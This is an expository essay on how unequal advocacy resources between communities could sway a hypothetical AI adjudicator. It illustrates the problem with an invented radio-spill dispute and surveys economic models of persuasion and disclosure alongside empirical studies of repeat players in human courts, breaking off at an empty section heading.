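# Unequal advocacy between communities before an AI adjudicator

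## The setting and what it means to argue better

Unequal advocacy before an AI adjudicator is a fairness problem in a political order where many self-governing communities with different values live side by side. A short list of shared rules governs what the communities may do to one another. An AI system, the adjudicator, interprets the rules, settles disputes between communities and enforces its rulings. Each side presents its case through an advocate, which may be a person or another AI system. Communities will differ in advocacy capacity, meaning what a party can bring to a case: the skill of its advocates, the evidence it has gathered, and the quality and amount of its argument. Outcomes should depend on the merits, meaning the strength of a party's case under the rules and facts, whoever presents it. The questions are how far differences in advocacy capacity would decide outcomes instead,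 and whether the adjudicator could correct for them.

Nobody has built such an adjudicator, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models, from human courts and experiments on trial procedure, from studies of AI systems that judge, debate, bargain and persuade, and from institutions that have tried to make the two sides more equal.

### Communities under shared rules

The arrangement predates the idea of putting an AI system in charge of it. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued that people differ too much for one kind of society to be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people found, join, reshape and leave communities as they like, but nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. In his initial, idealised model, one community can affect another only by drawing away its members. Nozick accepted that real communities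 affect each other in other ways and would need a means of settling disputes. He assigned this to a central authority, which would also stop communities from seizing one another's people or assets. It would judge only the conflicts that communities could not settle peacefully themselves. He left the question of how to keep that authority in check to the existing literature on federations and the division of powers.

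Forty years later the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Like-minded groups settle islands under their own charters. A minimal common government called UniGov bans war between them, stops pollution that crosses borders, and protects each community's choice of how much contact to have with the rest. No community may broadcast a kind of media at another that wants to avoid it.

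Alexander wants a neutral principle at the centre because he distrusts open-ended argument. Once a government may act against any indirect harm, he writes, each group can describe whatever it dislikes as a harm, the arguments never end, and the more powerful groups presumably win them. This is a worry about unequal advocacy. A short rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what counts as broadcasting *at* a community. Nozick did not assume that any set of principles would be precise enough to give unambiguous guidance in particular situations. Whoever interprets the rules will have to listen to arguments about them, and some communities will argue better than others.

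### A dispute about signals

In an invented case, Lowmoor is a farming community of four thousand people who have declined all outside broadcasts but use handheld radios for work and emergencies. Port Sabine, a rich trading city forty kilometres away, has recently put up a tall radio relay for its shipping. Since spring, Lowmoor's handsets have been picking up scraps of speech and music at night. Lowmoor complains to the adjudicator under a shared rule that no community shall interfere with another by signals the other has declined to receive.

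The complaint contains a factual dispute, meaning one with a correct answer that someone could check the verdict against. An engineer with enough instruments could find out whether the speech comes from Port Sabine's relay. If it does, the complaint also raises an interpretive dispute, meaning one about what a rule means, on which competent judges can disagree. The relay points out to sea, and its signals merely spill over the hills. The drafters did not say whether spill counts as interference or whether the rule covers only signals meant for the other side.

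Both kinds are ordinary. Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004) traces legal disputes to imperfect knowledge of law and fact, to general wording that leaves the content of rules partly unspecified, and to people's partiality towards their own interests. All three are present between Lowmoor and Port Sabine, and partiality makes the other two worse because each side will sincerely think the more natural reading is the one that suits it.

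An interpretive dispute may not have a right answer. In 1988, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued for equalising the two sides' legal resources in civil cases, an argument that depends on one party deserving to win. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) notes in *Leveling Down Legal Resources* that even Wertheimer did not claim that every case has a unique right answer.

### Three ways of arguing better

Port Sabine could have the upper hand because its advocate is stronger. Suppose both sides have the same file, which contains Lowmoor's log of the stray speech and the relay's log of its transmissions. Port Sabine's AI advocate points out that the logs don't match, because the speech seems to fall at hours when the relay was idle. But Lowmoor's log uses summer time and the relay's does not. Lowmoor's cheaper advocate doesn't notice that it only needs to shift one log by an hour.

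Having more evidence is a different advantage from arguing better. Port Sabine can put forty measuring stations along the hills for a month, while Lowmoor has a farmer's notebook. Lowmoor's advocate cannot produce readings that nobody took, however clever it is. Port Sabine can also choose which readings to hand over.

Advocates can also differ in how they frame a case, which adds no facts. Suppose both sides accept that the handsets picked up speech on 60 nights out of 90, for about three minutes each time. Lowmoor's advocate can truthfully say that its people hear strangers' voices two nights out of three, and Port Sabine's can truthfully say that the whole complaint concerns three hours in three months. Port Sabine's advocate goes on to compare the relay to a lighthouse, whose beam lands on whatever is in its path. Lowmoor's might have compared it to a neighbour shouting over the wall.

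A community with money can buy all three, so in practice they will tend to occur together. Values matter too, since a community like Lowmoor might refuse AI advocates on principle. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), which sorts unequal access to AI agents by availability, quality and quantity, allows for this possibility. Where communities exist because people want to live differently, they will choose some of the inequality themselves.

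The advantages still need separating, because they bear on the merits in different ways. Readings that a party hands over honestly help the adjudicator find out what happened, whoever paid for them. A skilled advocate will expose a real error in the other side's log, but will also exploit a harmless one. Framing is no evidence of where the speech came from. It is harder to dismiss in the interpretive dispute, where whether spill is more like a lighthouse or more like a shout is nearly the question itself. A remedy for one advantage may also leave another in place. If someone lent Lowmoor an advocate as good as Port Sabine's, Lowmoor would still have one notebook against forty stations.

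In the factual dispute, the likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move the adjudicator. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the relay was off for repairs one night, and Lowmoor's handsets stayed quiet. The handsets were certain to be quiet if the relay is the source, but had only their usual one-in-three chance of a quiet night if the source is something else. The silence is therefore three times more probable if the relay is the source, so the likelihood ratio is 3. An adjudicator that began at even odds should move to odds of three to one, or a probability of 75%.

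That ratio does not depend on how eloquently anybody reports the silence. If the adjudicator ends up at 90% after hearing Lowmoor's advocate on this one point, it has treated a ratio of 3 as though it were 9. Selecting which nights to report does change the ratio. If the relay had been off on four nights, and Lowmoor's advocate had reported a quiet one and omitted the rest, the ratio would fall to little more than 1, because one quiet night in four is likely whatever the source. An adjudicator that knows only what the parties choose to tell it may have no way of noticing the omission.

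The interpretive dispute offers no such yardstick. Quiet handsets are no more probable on one reading of "interfere" than on the other.

### Winning a case and winning a reading

If Port Sabine wins because a farmer's notebook is weak evidence, only Lowmoor bears the loss. If it wins because the adjudicator holds that only aimed signals can interfere, every community with a transmitter gains some freedom, and all those that have declined broadcasts lose their protection against spill, including communities that never knew about the case and had no advocate in it.

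Solum sees this as the main function of legal procedure. Judgments give content to general rules, and people act on that content long after the case closes. So an advantage in advocacy matters more in disputes over interpretation than the stakes of any one case suggest. Port Sabine plans more relays and has reason to spend heavily on arguing for a favorable reading, while Lowmoor hopes never to come back and mostly wants quiet nights. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who are often in court can litigate to shape the rules this way. A single AI adjudicator could strengthen this effect. When many judges hear similar cases, some may resist a clever reading that others have accepted, but one system that hears every case will apply its reading everywhere.

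### What a correction would be for

A designer who wants the adjudicator to correct for advocacy has to say what the correction should achieve. The obvious aim is more accurate verdicts. The adjudicator should find against Port Sabine if and only if its relay is the source.

Equal chances for equally good cases are a separate requirement. If Lowmoor had owned the relay and Port Sabine had brought the complaint on the same facts, the complaint should have been just as likely to succeed. People disagree about whether this matters in its own right. Gilles and Friedman, reviewing *Equal Justice* by the legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith, see his central challenge as showing that unequal legal resources do harm beyond the harm of the poor having too little. On the view he has to rebut, once Lowmoor has a competent advocate and a few decent instruments, it has no grounds to object, even if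 Port Sabine has ten times as much.

The remaining aim is verdicts that losers can accept. The hard question of procedural justice, as Solum calls it, is why a party should regard itself as bound by a judgment that it believes, or even knows, to be wrong. The judgment's correctness can't always be the reason, because no affordable procedure avoids every error. Solum answers that a loser has reason to comply if the procedure gave it a meaningful opportunity to take part and struck a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. Communities with few values in common will often need that answer, since the loser will seldom like much about the result.

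Wertheimer expected equal resources to make just results more probable, so that equalizing the sides' chances would also improve accuracy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies with a numerical example. A richer and a poorer side have a series of disputes, each side deserves to win half of them, and the court decides 80% correctly when resources are equal. If the richer side then outspends the other and wins 60% of the cases, its extra wins could be cases that it deserved to win and would otherwise have lost, or cases that it deserved to lose.

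| | Level resources | Unequal, extra wins deserved | Unequal, extra wins undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer side's share of all wins | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Richer side wins when it is in the right | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Poorer side wins when it is in the right | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 90% | 70% |

When resources are unequal, both columns have the same win record and the same 20-point gap between equally good cases. We therefore can't distinguish the two situations by counting wins, even though bringing the richer side down to the poorer side's level would lower accuracy by ten points in one and raise it by ten in the other.

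Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds it more plausible that money mainly protects the rich from wrongful defeat, because a good defence prevents a loss by default and challenges the other camp to produce hard evidence. This is an intuition, and it has an exception for cases where the opponent fails to put up a good enough case, as a community with one notebook is likely to do. The arithmetic still holds, and the signals dispute shows how it could matter. Suppose the adjudicator refuses to look at the readings from the forty stations because Lowmoor could not match them. The two sides then have equal chances, but if those readings would have traced the speech to a smuggler's boat offshore, the adjudicator has blamed the wrong party.

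Acceptance can conflict with both of the other aims. The adjudicator might ignore the advocates, send out its own instruments and announce the answer. That could well be the most accurate course, and it would make Port Sabine's money useless, but neither community would have had a hearing. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied dispute resolution, made the related claim that inquisitorial procedure, in which the court investigates for itself, gives priority to truth, while adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their own cases, gives priority to justice between them. Their claim has been influential, but Sevier (2020) points out in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* that no one had directly tested whether the public sees courts that way.

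The adjudicator might instead mark down Port Sabine's arguments because a strong advocate made them. Over many cases, this could bring the two communities' chances of winning closer together. But in a case where Port Sabine was right, it would lose because it had argued well, and it could fairly refuse to respect the result. Equal chances are also a weak aim on their own, since a coin toss would achieve them.

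How much weight each aim should get depends on the kind of dispute. The adjudicator can be right or wrong about where the speech came from, so accuracy has a strong claim to come first in disputes about that. But there may be no correct answer to whether spill is interference. In disputes of that kind, an adjudicator that aimed only at accuracy would have nothing to correct towards, and a better advocate wins the most.

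## Formal models of when truth wins and when resources win

Economists have spent forty years modelling judges who depend on what interested parties tell them. They specify what each side knows, what it can prove, what proof costs and how the judge draws conclusions, then work out what each side will do. Nobody designed the models below for AI systems, but each makes specific assumptions about the judge, so a designer can check which of them an AI adjudicator would meet.

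### Evidence that parties can hide but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models a decision-maker who gets information only from people with a stake in the decision. A party can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever it discloses. Economists call this verifiable disclosure.

Verifiable disclosure can force a party to reveal everything even when it has no opponent. Suppose Port Sabine knows how strongly its relay spills over the hills, on a scale from 0 to 10, and can either hand over a certified measurement or say nothing. The adjudicator begins with no idea where on the scale the figure lies, so it might take silence to mean a 5. But then any city with a figure below 5 would do better to show its measurement, and only cities between 5 and 10 would stay quiet. An adjudicator that works this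 out will take silence to mean 7.5, so cities with a 6 or a 7 will show their measurements too. Silence then implies 8.75, and so on up to 10, when Port Sabine gains nothing by hiding its figure, whatever it is.

A sophisticated decision-maker, in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, reasons this way and needs no competition between parties, but it must know what the party wants and that the party has the figure. Suppose the adjudicator thinks Port Sabine is as likely to have taken no measurement as to have taken one. A silent city may then have no result to hide, so the chain of reasoning stops early, at about 5.9 on the same scale. A city that has measured a 9 can withhold the result and be treated as a 5.9.

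The adjudicator could refuse to make this allowance and treat all silence as a 10. That would force Port Sabine to disclose its result, but it would also treat every community that couldn't afford an instrument as though it were hiding the worst possible result.

An unsophisticated decision-maker draws no conclusions from silence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises the assumption as being that it becomes informed only if it receives the information. If Port Sabine is the only party before it, it will believe whatever Port Sabine chooses to show. An opponent can help, because Lowmoor would like to show anything Port Sabine leaves out to protect itself. Milgrom and Roberts found that the unsophisticated decision-maker learns everything if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

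This result depends on two assumptions that fail when the parties have unequal capacity. The first is that the party that wants a fact known has the evidence for it. Lowmoor wants to show the adjudicator the worst night's readings from the forty stations, but only Port Sabine has them. The second is that presenting evidence costs nothing. If certifying and explaining a reading costs more than quiet nights are worth to Lowmoor, it won't present the reading even when it supports its case.

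Opposed interests can fail to bring out the truth when both sides want to hide the same fact, however much capacity they have. If the readings also show that both communities' transmitters drown out a third community's distress channel, neither side will bring it up.

### Choosing which test to run

Parties also choose what to investigate, which gives them some power even over a perfectly rational judge who sees every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who must report an investigation in full but may choose its design. The judge starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty and cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. The prosecutor, who wants only convictions, does best with a design that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent.

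Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how it works, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at one half for each of the 60 and convicts them all, since convicting is then as good as acquitting. The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty and decides 70 cases correctly. Acquitting everybody without an investigation would also have decided 70 correctly, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

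A defendant who could commission a rival investigation might stop this. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, ask when competition reliably brings out more information, and they begin with an example where it brings out less. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can publish a test of its own drug or publish nothing.

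| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% of patients | 40% of patients |
| Company publishes | 20% of patients | 34% of patients |

A company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore publish nothing and get 25% each, although they would get 34% each if both published. A single owner of both companies would publish everything. The problem disappears if each company can test the other's drug, because each would then want to expose its rival.

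Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that competing parties can't reveal less than colluding ones would, whatever their goals, if each party alone can produce any information that all of them could produce together. Lowmoor and Port Sabine are far from meeting that condition. Giving Lowmoor the right to order free tests on the relay would bring them closer than lending it a better advocate.

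The judge in this model is an ideal reasoner who takes in everything without effort, and the tests are free and public. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that they assume no party can drown out the others with useless messages. An AI advocate can write ten thousand pages as easily as ten, so the model would not fit an adjudicator with any limit on its attention.

### Evidence that costs money, taken at face value

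*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) analyses a judge that is easier to mislead. Each side pays for its own evidence. The judge updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, but it takes the evidence at face value because it doesn't see what each side spent or how spending produces evidence, and doesn't try to guess.

Let π be the judge's probability, before the hearing, that Lowmoor is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds π/(1 − π) by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the judge perceives this ratio as the strength of Lowmoor's evidence divided by the strength of Port Sabine's. (Their general version also allows the judge to favour one side's evidence by a fixed factor, and to be more or less sensitive to differences in strength. They borrow its shape from experiments on how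 people perceive brightness and loudness.)

The strength of a side's evidence depends on its spending, R, and on the truth. Lowmoor produces evidence of strength φ·f(R), where f rises with spending, and Port Sabine produces evidence of strength (1 − φ)·f(R). If Lowmoor is in the right, φ is more than one half, so the same money buys Lowmoor more. Putting the pieces together gives

odds that Lowmoor is right = π/(1 − π) × φ/(1 − φ) × f(Lowmoor's spending)/f(Port Sabine's spending)

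The model multiplies the judge's bias, the truth and the two sides' resources, so a high value for one factor can make up for a low value for another.

Suppose that the judge starts at even odds, that φ is three quarters, and that evidence grows in proportion to spending. Lowmoor's better case then carries a weight of 3 to 1. If both sides spend equally, the judge ends up 75% confident that Lowmoor is right. If Port Sabine spends three times as much as Lowmoor, that confidence falls to 50%, because the extra spending exactly cancels the advantage of being right. At six times the spending, it falls to 33%. Prejudice can hurt Lowmoor as much as unequal spending does. A judge who starts out only 25% confident that Lowmoor is right ends up at 50% when both sides spend equally.

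These are the judge's beliefs, but a community cares about verdicts. If the judge decided at random, finding for Lowmoor with a probability equal to its belief, Lowmoor would win 75%, 50% and 33% of the time. Most judges would instead pick the more probable side. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that the percentages still hold from the parties' point of view if the parties regard every value of π, the judge's prior belief, as equally likely. Under a stricter standard of proof, with the judge finding for Lowmoor only when at least 90% sure, Lowmoor's chance of winning at equal spending would drop from 75% to 25%.

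When the parties know the judge's starting belief, their spending determines the outcome with certainty. If the judge is known to start at even odds, Port Sabine is certain to win if it spends at least three times as much as Lowmoor, and otherwise Lowmoor is certain to win. An AI adjudicator that treats like cases alike, and that parties can try out on practice cases, may be far easier to predict than a human judge. A rich community would then know roughly how much it had to spend to be sure of winning.

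In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya set out a later version of the model in which each side's resources include its organisation as well as its money. The organisation provides expertise, databases and access to the decision-maker, and a better one produces stronger evidence from the same budget. They note that the decision-maker does not discount any of these advantages.

The model takes spending as given, but we can work out what each side would choose to spend. If evidence is proportional to spending, raising either side's budget by 1% shifts the odds by 1% in its favour, so the same percentage increase improves either side's chances by the same amount. Each side will spend until another 1% would cost as much as it gains, so budgets end up proportional to the stakes. If Port Sabine plans more relays and a favourable ruling is worth six times as much to it as to Lowmoor, it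 will spend six times as much. Lowmoor will then win a third of the time when it has the better case, even if both communities can borrow as much as they like.

### When a naive judge gets it right

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that is prejudiced and mistakes hand-picked evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

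*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes the set-up as a coin-flipping experiment. The jury wants to know how often a coin lands heads. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Each side pays for its own flips and reports only the results that favour it. The jury adds up the reported heads and tails, along with a few imaginary flips that represent its prejudices, and takes the share of heads as its estimate.

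To see why this works, suppose the coin lands heads three times in four. The plaintiff needs 1⅓ flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs four to get a tail. Each side keeps flipping until another useful result is no longer worth the flips it takes. One more head moves the jury's estimate by an amount proportional to the tails already counted, and one more tail moves it by an amount proportional to the heads. Because a tail takes three times as many flips as a head, both sides stop only when a tail would also move the estimate three times as far. This happens when there are three heads for every tail, which is the true proportion. The imaginary heads and tails don't change this result, because a side that starts with a few of them collects fewer real ones.

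The calculation assumes that both sides pay the same price per flip. If each flip costs the plaintiff three times as much as the defendant, heads and tails become equally expensive to find and the jury's estimate falls to 50%. At six times the price, it falls to 33%. The contest model gave the same figures for unequal budgets. If flips are too expensive for the plaintiff, the plaintiff will stop producing evidence.

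Prejudice doesn't always drop out either. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury has a bias that only adds to the evidence. In 2000, Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino challenged the result with a jury whose bias multiplies the evidence. Botelho reports that competition between the parties does not remove this kind of bias and can make it worse. In the coin example, a jury that starts with five imaginary heads gives the plaintiff a fixed advantage that the defendant can overcome, while the advantage from a jury that counts every head twice grows with each head. An AI adjudicator that consistently favored a certain style of argument would resemble the jury that counts heads twice.

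Differences in cost can also skew the outcome in a court with even-handed rules. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) models a court that would reach the same assessment if the two sides swapped their submissions. Both sides search the same pool of evidence, such as the opinions of qualified experts, and each presents the best it has found. The side with cheaper searches still does better.

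Suppose honest experts' estimates of the relay's spill are spread evenly between 0 and 10, each side submits the estimate that favors it most, and the court takes the midpoint of the two. If each side consults nine experts, Lowmoor's highest estimate will be about 9 and Port Sabine's lowest about 1, so the court arrives at 5. If Lowmoor can afford only one expert while Port Sabine still consults nine, Lowmoor's estimate will on average be 5 and the court arrives at 3, even though every expert was honest and the court treated both sides alike. To correct for this, the court would have to know how long each side had searched and what it had left out, which Daughety and Reinganum's court doesn't know.

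They find a further advantage for defendants in trials that settle liability before damages. A defendant who loses on liability stands to pay the award plus the cost of the damages stage, while a plaintiff who wins gains the award minus that cost, so the defendant has more at stake and searches harder. Plaintiffs who foresee this may not sue, even with a good case, so a community in Lowmoor's position may never appear in the adjudicator's records.

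### Why use partisans at all

An adjudicator could avoid hand-picked evidence by sending out a neutral investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why that investigator might bring back less evidence than two partisans would. In the model, as Beniers and colleagues describe it, a decision-maker chooses between option A, option B and leaving things as they are. There may be a good reason for A, a good reason for B, both or neither. The decision-maker weighs any evidence correctly but cannot verify how hard an investigator has searched, so it can only tie the investigator's pay to the decision that results.

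If an investigator searches for reasons on both sides and finds them, the reasons cancel out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are. The result looks the same as if the investigator had not searched.

Suppose that each search costs 1 and has a 40% chance of success. An advocate for A earns a bonus only if A's search succeeds and B's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make the search worthwhile. The two advocates together cost the decision-maker 2 on average, which equals the cost of the searches. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision is A or B has a 40% chance of earning it after one search and a 48% chance after two. Because the second search adds only eight percentage points, the bonus has to be 12.5 to make that search worthwhile, and the investigator costs 6 on average. If searches succeeded more than half the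 time, a second search would reduce the investigator's chance of a bonus, and no bonus of this kind would persuade the investigator to do both.

The advocates in this calculation have the same search costs. In a dispute between communities, the bonus is whatever winning is worth to each community, and one that values winning at less than about four times the cost of a search will not search. Its opponent's chance of getting its way then rises from 24% to 40%, though neither side's case has changed. Timing can have a similar effect. Beniers and colleagues note that once one side has found its evidence, the other can at best achieve a draw and may stop looking. A thick dossier from Port Sabine on the first day could keep Lowmoor from searching at all.

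The argument for partisans also assumes that the decision-maker cannot check how hard an investigator works. An adjudicator with its own AI investigator could log every search, which would reduce the need for bonuses. The parties might still know better where to look. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with one that averages a neutral sample. The first has the advantage of better-informed partisans and the second of a neutral inquiry, and neither was better in all circumstances.

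### The same evidence, read differently

Two communities might have the same evidence but disagree about what it means. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled this kind of dispute as a contest between two explanations, in which the court chooses the one that makes the evidence more probable. In the model, each party can find the explanation that serves it best without using any resources, so neither has the more skilled advocate.

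If the court can always tell which explanation is more probable, both parties offer the best one, because a party that exaggerates loses to an opponent who exaggerates slightly less. If the court sometimes errs, exaggerating lowers a party's chance of winning but increases what it gains if it wins. Both parties then depart from the best explanation, and they do so by different amounts unless exaggerations in both directions fit the evidence equally well. On average, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the more extreme and less probable explanation. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing explanations or as evidence accumulates. An adjudicator that read evidence more accurately than a human court would therefore reduce the bias without having to know who the advocates were.

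These models concern factual disputes. In a dispute over what "interfere" means, there is no best explanation for competition to push the parties towards. Skaperdas and Vaidya face the same problem when they apply their formula to lobbying, where the question is what policy to adopt. They suggest replacing the truth with whatever policy the official considers natural or fair. For Lowmoor and Port Sabine, φ would then stand for the adjudicator's sense of whether spill counts as interference, which would be hard to distinguish from bias. The formula could still describe how far money moves the ruling, but not whether the ruling moves in the wrong direction.

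### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages in these models depend heavily on the choice of formula. Skaperdas and Vaidya also derived a version in which money buys a better chance of finding one piece of evidence, rather than stronger evidence. In its simplest form, a side's probability of winning is one half plus a fraction of the difference between the two sides' chances of finding something. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, found that under this rule each side's best budget doesn't depend on what the other spends. The effect of money is also limited, because no budget can raise the chance of finding evidence above 100%.

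The table shows how likely Lowmoor is to win with the better case under four sets of assumptions. All four assume that the judge is unbiased and that the truth gives Lowmoor a 3-to-1 advantage in producing evidence.

| Port Sabine's spending | Evidence proportional to spending | Evidence grows with the square root of spending | Proportional evidence, judge's starting belief known | Money buys a chance of finding evidence |
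|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to Lowmoor's | 75% | 75% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 times | 50% | 63% | 0% | 58% |
| 6 times | 33% | 55% | 0% | 56% |
| 100 times | 3% | 23% | 0% | 55% |

In the last column, a side that spends R finds evidence with probability R/(R + 1), multiplied by ¾ for Lowmoor and ¼ for Port Sabine, and the fraction is set at 0.4. Other values would change the figures, but the column would still level off. With six times Lowmoor's budget, Port Sabine is certain to win under one set of assumptions but less likely to win than Lowmoor under two others.

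The models are useful for finding the conditions under which resources matter. Under verifiable disclosure, for instance, a naive judge won't be misled if, for each fact, somebody who wants it known has the proof and can afford to present it. A designer can check whether that holds for a given pair of communities. The theory doesn't establish whether truth or resources would win before an AI adjudicator. Measuring the size of the effect requires giving the same case to the same judge with stronger and weaker advocates, or finding a court where something close to that has already happened.

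## Win records in human courts

Because no court hears the same case twice with different lawyers, researchers have counted how often stronger parties beat weaker ones over thousands of cases, and then tried to work out how much of the difference in win rates comes from advocacy.

Most of this research tests ideas from one essay, Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Galanter asked how a legal system that treats everybody alike could still favour the rich and powerful. He offered his answers as conjectures, based on an unsystematic reading of the literature on American courts.

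### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter sorted parties by how often they go to court. A repeat player, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, has many similar cases, little at stake in each, and the means to pursue its interests over the long run. A one-shotter, such as an accident victim or a divorcing spouse, is rarely in court and has a claim that is either very large relative to their means or too small to be worth enforcing. Most parties fall in between. Repeat players are usually richer, but a destitute alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is also often in court and gains little from the experience.

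Galanter's essay lists nine advantages of repeat players. They know in advance what a court will look for, so they write the contracts and keep the records. They have ready access to specialists, and each new case costs them little to start. They also get to know the officials. The essay cites a small-claims court where a few creditors appeared so regularly that the clerk became more receptive to their version of events than to a stranger's.

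In bargaining, a repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. A repeat player with a thousand cases can also risk losing some of them to do better on average, while a one-shotter with everything at stake in a single case will try to avoid the worst outcome. One-shotters also have an advantage in bargaining, because they will never meet the opponent again and can fight without fear of reprisal.

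The other four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby the people who write the rules and fight court cases to change them. They can tell which rules will make a practical difference and which will remain symbolic, and they have the resources to make sure that people follow the useful ones.

An AI adjudicator would have no clerk to befriend and might charge nothing for a hearing, which would remove some of Lowmoor's disadvantages. Port Sabine would keep its other advantages. Its logs would already be in the format the adjudicator handles best, and after fifty hearings its advocate would know which arguments tend to work.

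### Settling the bad cases and fighting the good ones

For communities under shared rules, the most important item on Galanter's list is the power to choose which cases end in a ruling. He divides the outcome of a case into a tangible result, such as money or quiet nights, and the rule it sets for later cases. A one-shotter cares about the tangible result, but a repeat player will give up some of it in one case to get a better rule for the next hundred. The repeat player therefore settles cases where it expects an unfavourable rule and fights or appeals those where it expects a good one. The one-shotter accepts the settlement because it gets the tangible result it wanted. Since settlements usually set no precedent, the precedents come to favour the repeat player, even if every judge is impartial.

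Suppose ten communities complain about spill from Port Sabine's relays. In five cases the spill drowns out emergency calls, and Port Sabine has a 30% chance of winning each one. In the other five it causes a faint hum, and the chance is 80%. If the adjudicator decided all ten, Port Sabine could expect to win 5.5. If Port Sabine instead turns down the power for the first five communities and contests the other cases, it can expect four wins and one loss. The adjudicator will then have based its interpretation of "interfere" entirely on cases about a faint hum.

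Galanter's example comes from the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith Act. The manufacturers wanted guidelines for the future, so they could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could fight the cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settle the others. Most dealers wanted money more than a precedent, and the manufacturers got a run of favourable rulings.

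A repeat player might get good precedents while losing most of its cases. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, credits Catherine Albiston with finding a way this could happen in employees' suits under the US Family and Medical Leave Act. An employer can ask the court for summary judgment, a decision on the claim without a trial. If the court grants it, the case ends with a ruling that later courts can follow; otherwise the case usually goes on to a settlement or a jury verdict, which adds little to the law. Lempert accepts the mechanism but doubts that Albiston's data show employers acting strategically, because they may have asked for summary judgment routinely and many of the judges were appointed by Presidents Reagan and Bush.

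The strategy also depends on the other side not caring about the rule. Galanter cites a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Almost nobody with a landlord problem had wanted justice or vindication of their rights, but 31% of those with a discrimination problem had. Communities that exist to live by their principles may resemble the second group. If Lowmoor wants a ruling that outsiders must leave it alone, Port Sabine can't settle the case by offering a quieter relay.

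Galanter didn't think that litigants' strategies were the main influence on the law. Legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' own preferences matter too, and only a small fraction of cases involve any disagreement about what the rule is. Twenty-five years later, Lempert added that nobody had tested whether repeat players' litigation shifts the rules in their favor over the long run. He suspected that rich parties gain far more from lobbying. So the part of the argument that bears most directly on interpretive disputes has the least evidence, since most researchers have counted wins, which are easier to measure.

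### How often the stronger party wins

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 cases from the supreme courts of sixteen US states, taking eighteen at random from each court for every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. They classed a party as stronger if its kind usually has more money or organisation than its opponent's.

These courts upheld about 60% of lower-court decisions, so whoever had won in the lower court usually won again. To allow for this, one can compare how often each side overturns a defeat. If stronger parties succeeded in 43% of their appeals and weaker parties in 38% of theirs, the stronger parties would have a net advantage of five points. The actual gap was about that size. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, put the weaker side's net disadvantage at less than 5% to 6% on many of the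 measures. Wheeler and colleagues called the advantage "rather small", though it recurred across periods, types of case and types of legal representation.

A small gap in win rates could be the sum of larger effects that partly cancel out. Wheeler and colleagues point out that a rich party may bring hopeless appeals just to cause delay, which lowers its win rate, and that a weaker party may prepare harder because the case matters more to it.

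The gaps were larger in the federal courts of appeals, which Donald Songer, Reginald Sheehan and Susan Haire studied over the years 1925 to 1988. Lempert gives their figures for how often each kind of party won when it appealed:

| Party bringing the appeal | Share won |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 51.3% |
| State and local governments | 45.5% |
| Businesses | 30.8% |
| Individuals | 26.1% |

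Most of the advantage belongs to governments. Farole, who examined five state supreme courts between 1975 and 1990, also suspected that governments do well because they are special litigants, and that repeat players in general may not share their success. Governments help write the law and choose the judges, and courts often have to defer to their decisions. No community should have that kind of influence over the adjudicator. The gap of under five points between businesses and individuals is therefore a better guide to Port Sabine and Lowmoor, although it may be too small, because businesses probably face governments and other businesses more often than individuals do.

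### Separating the lawyer from the client

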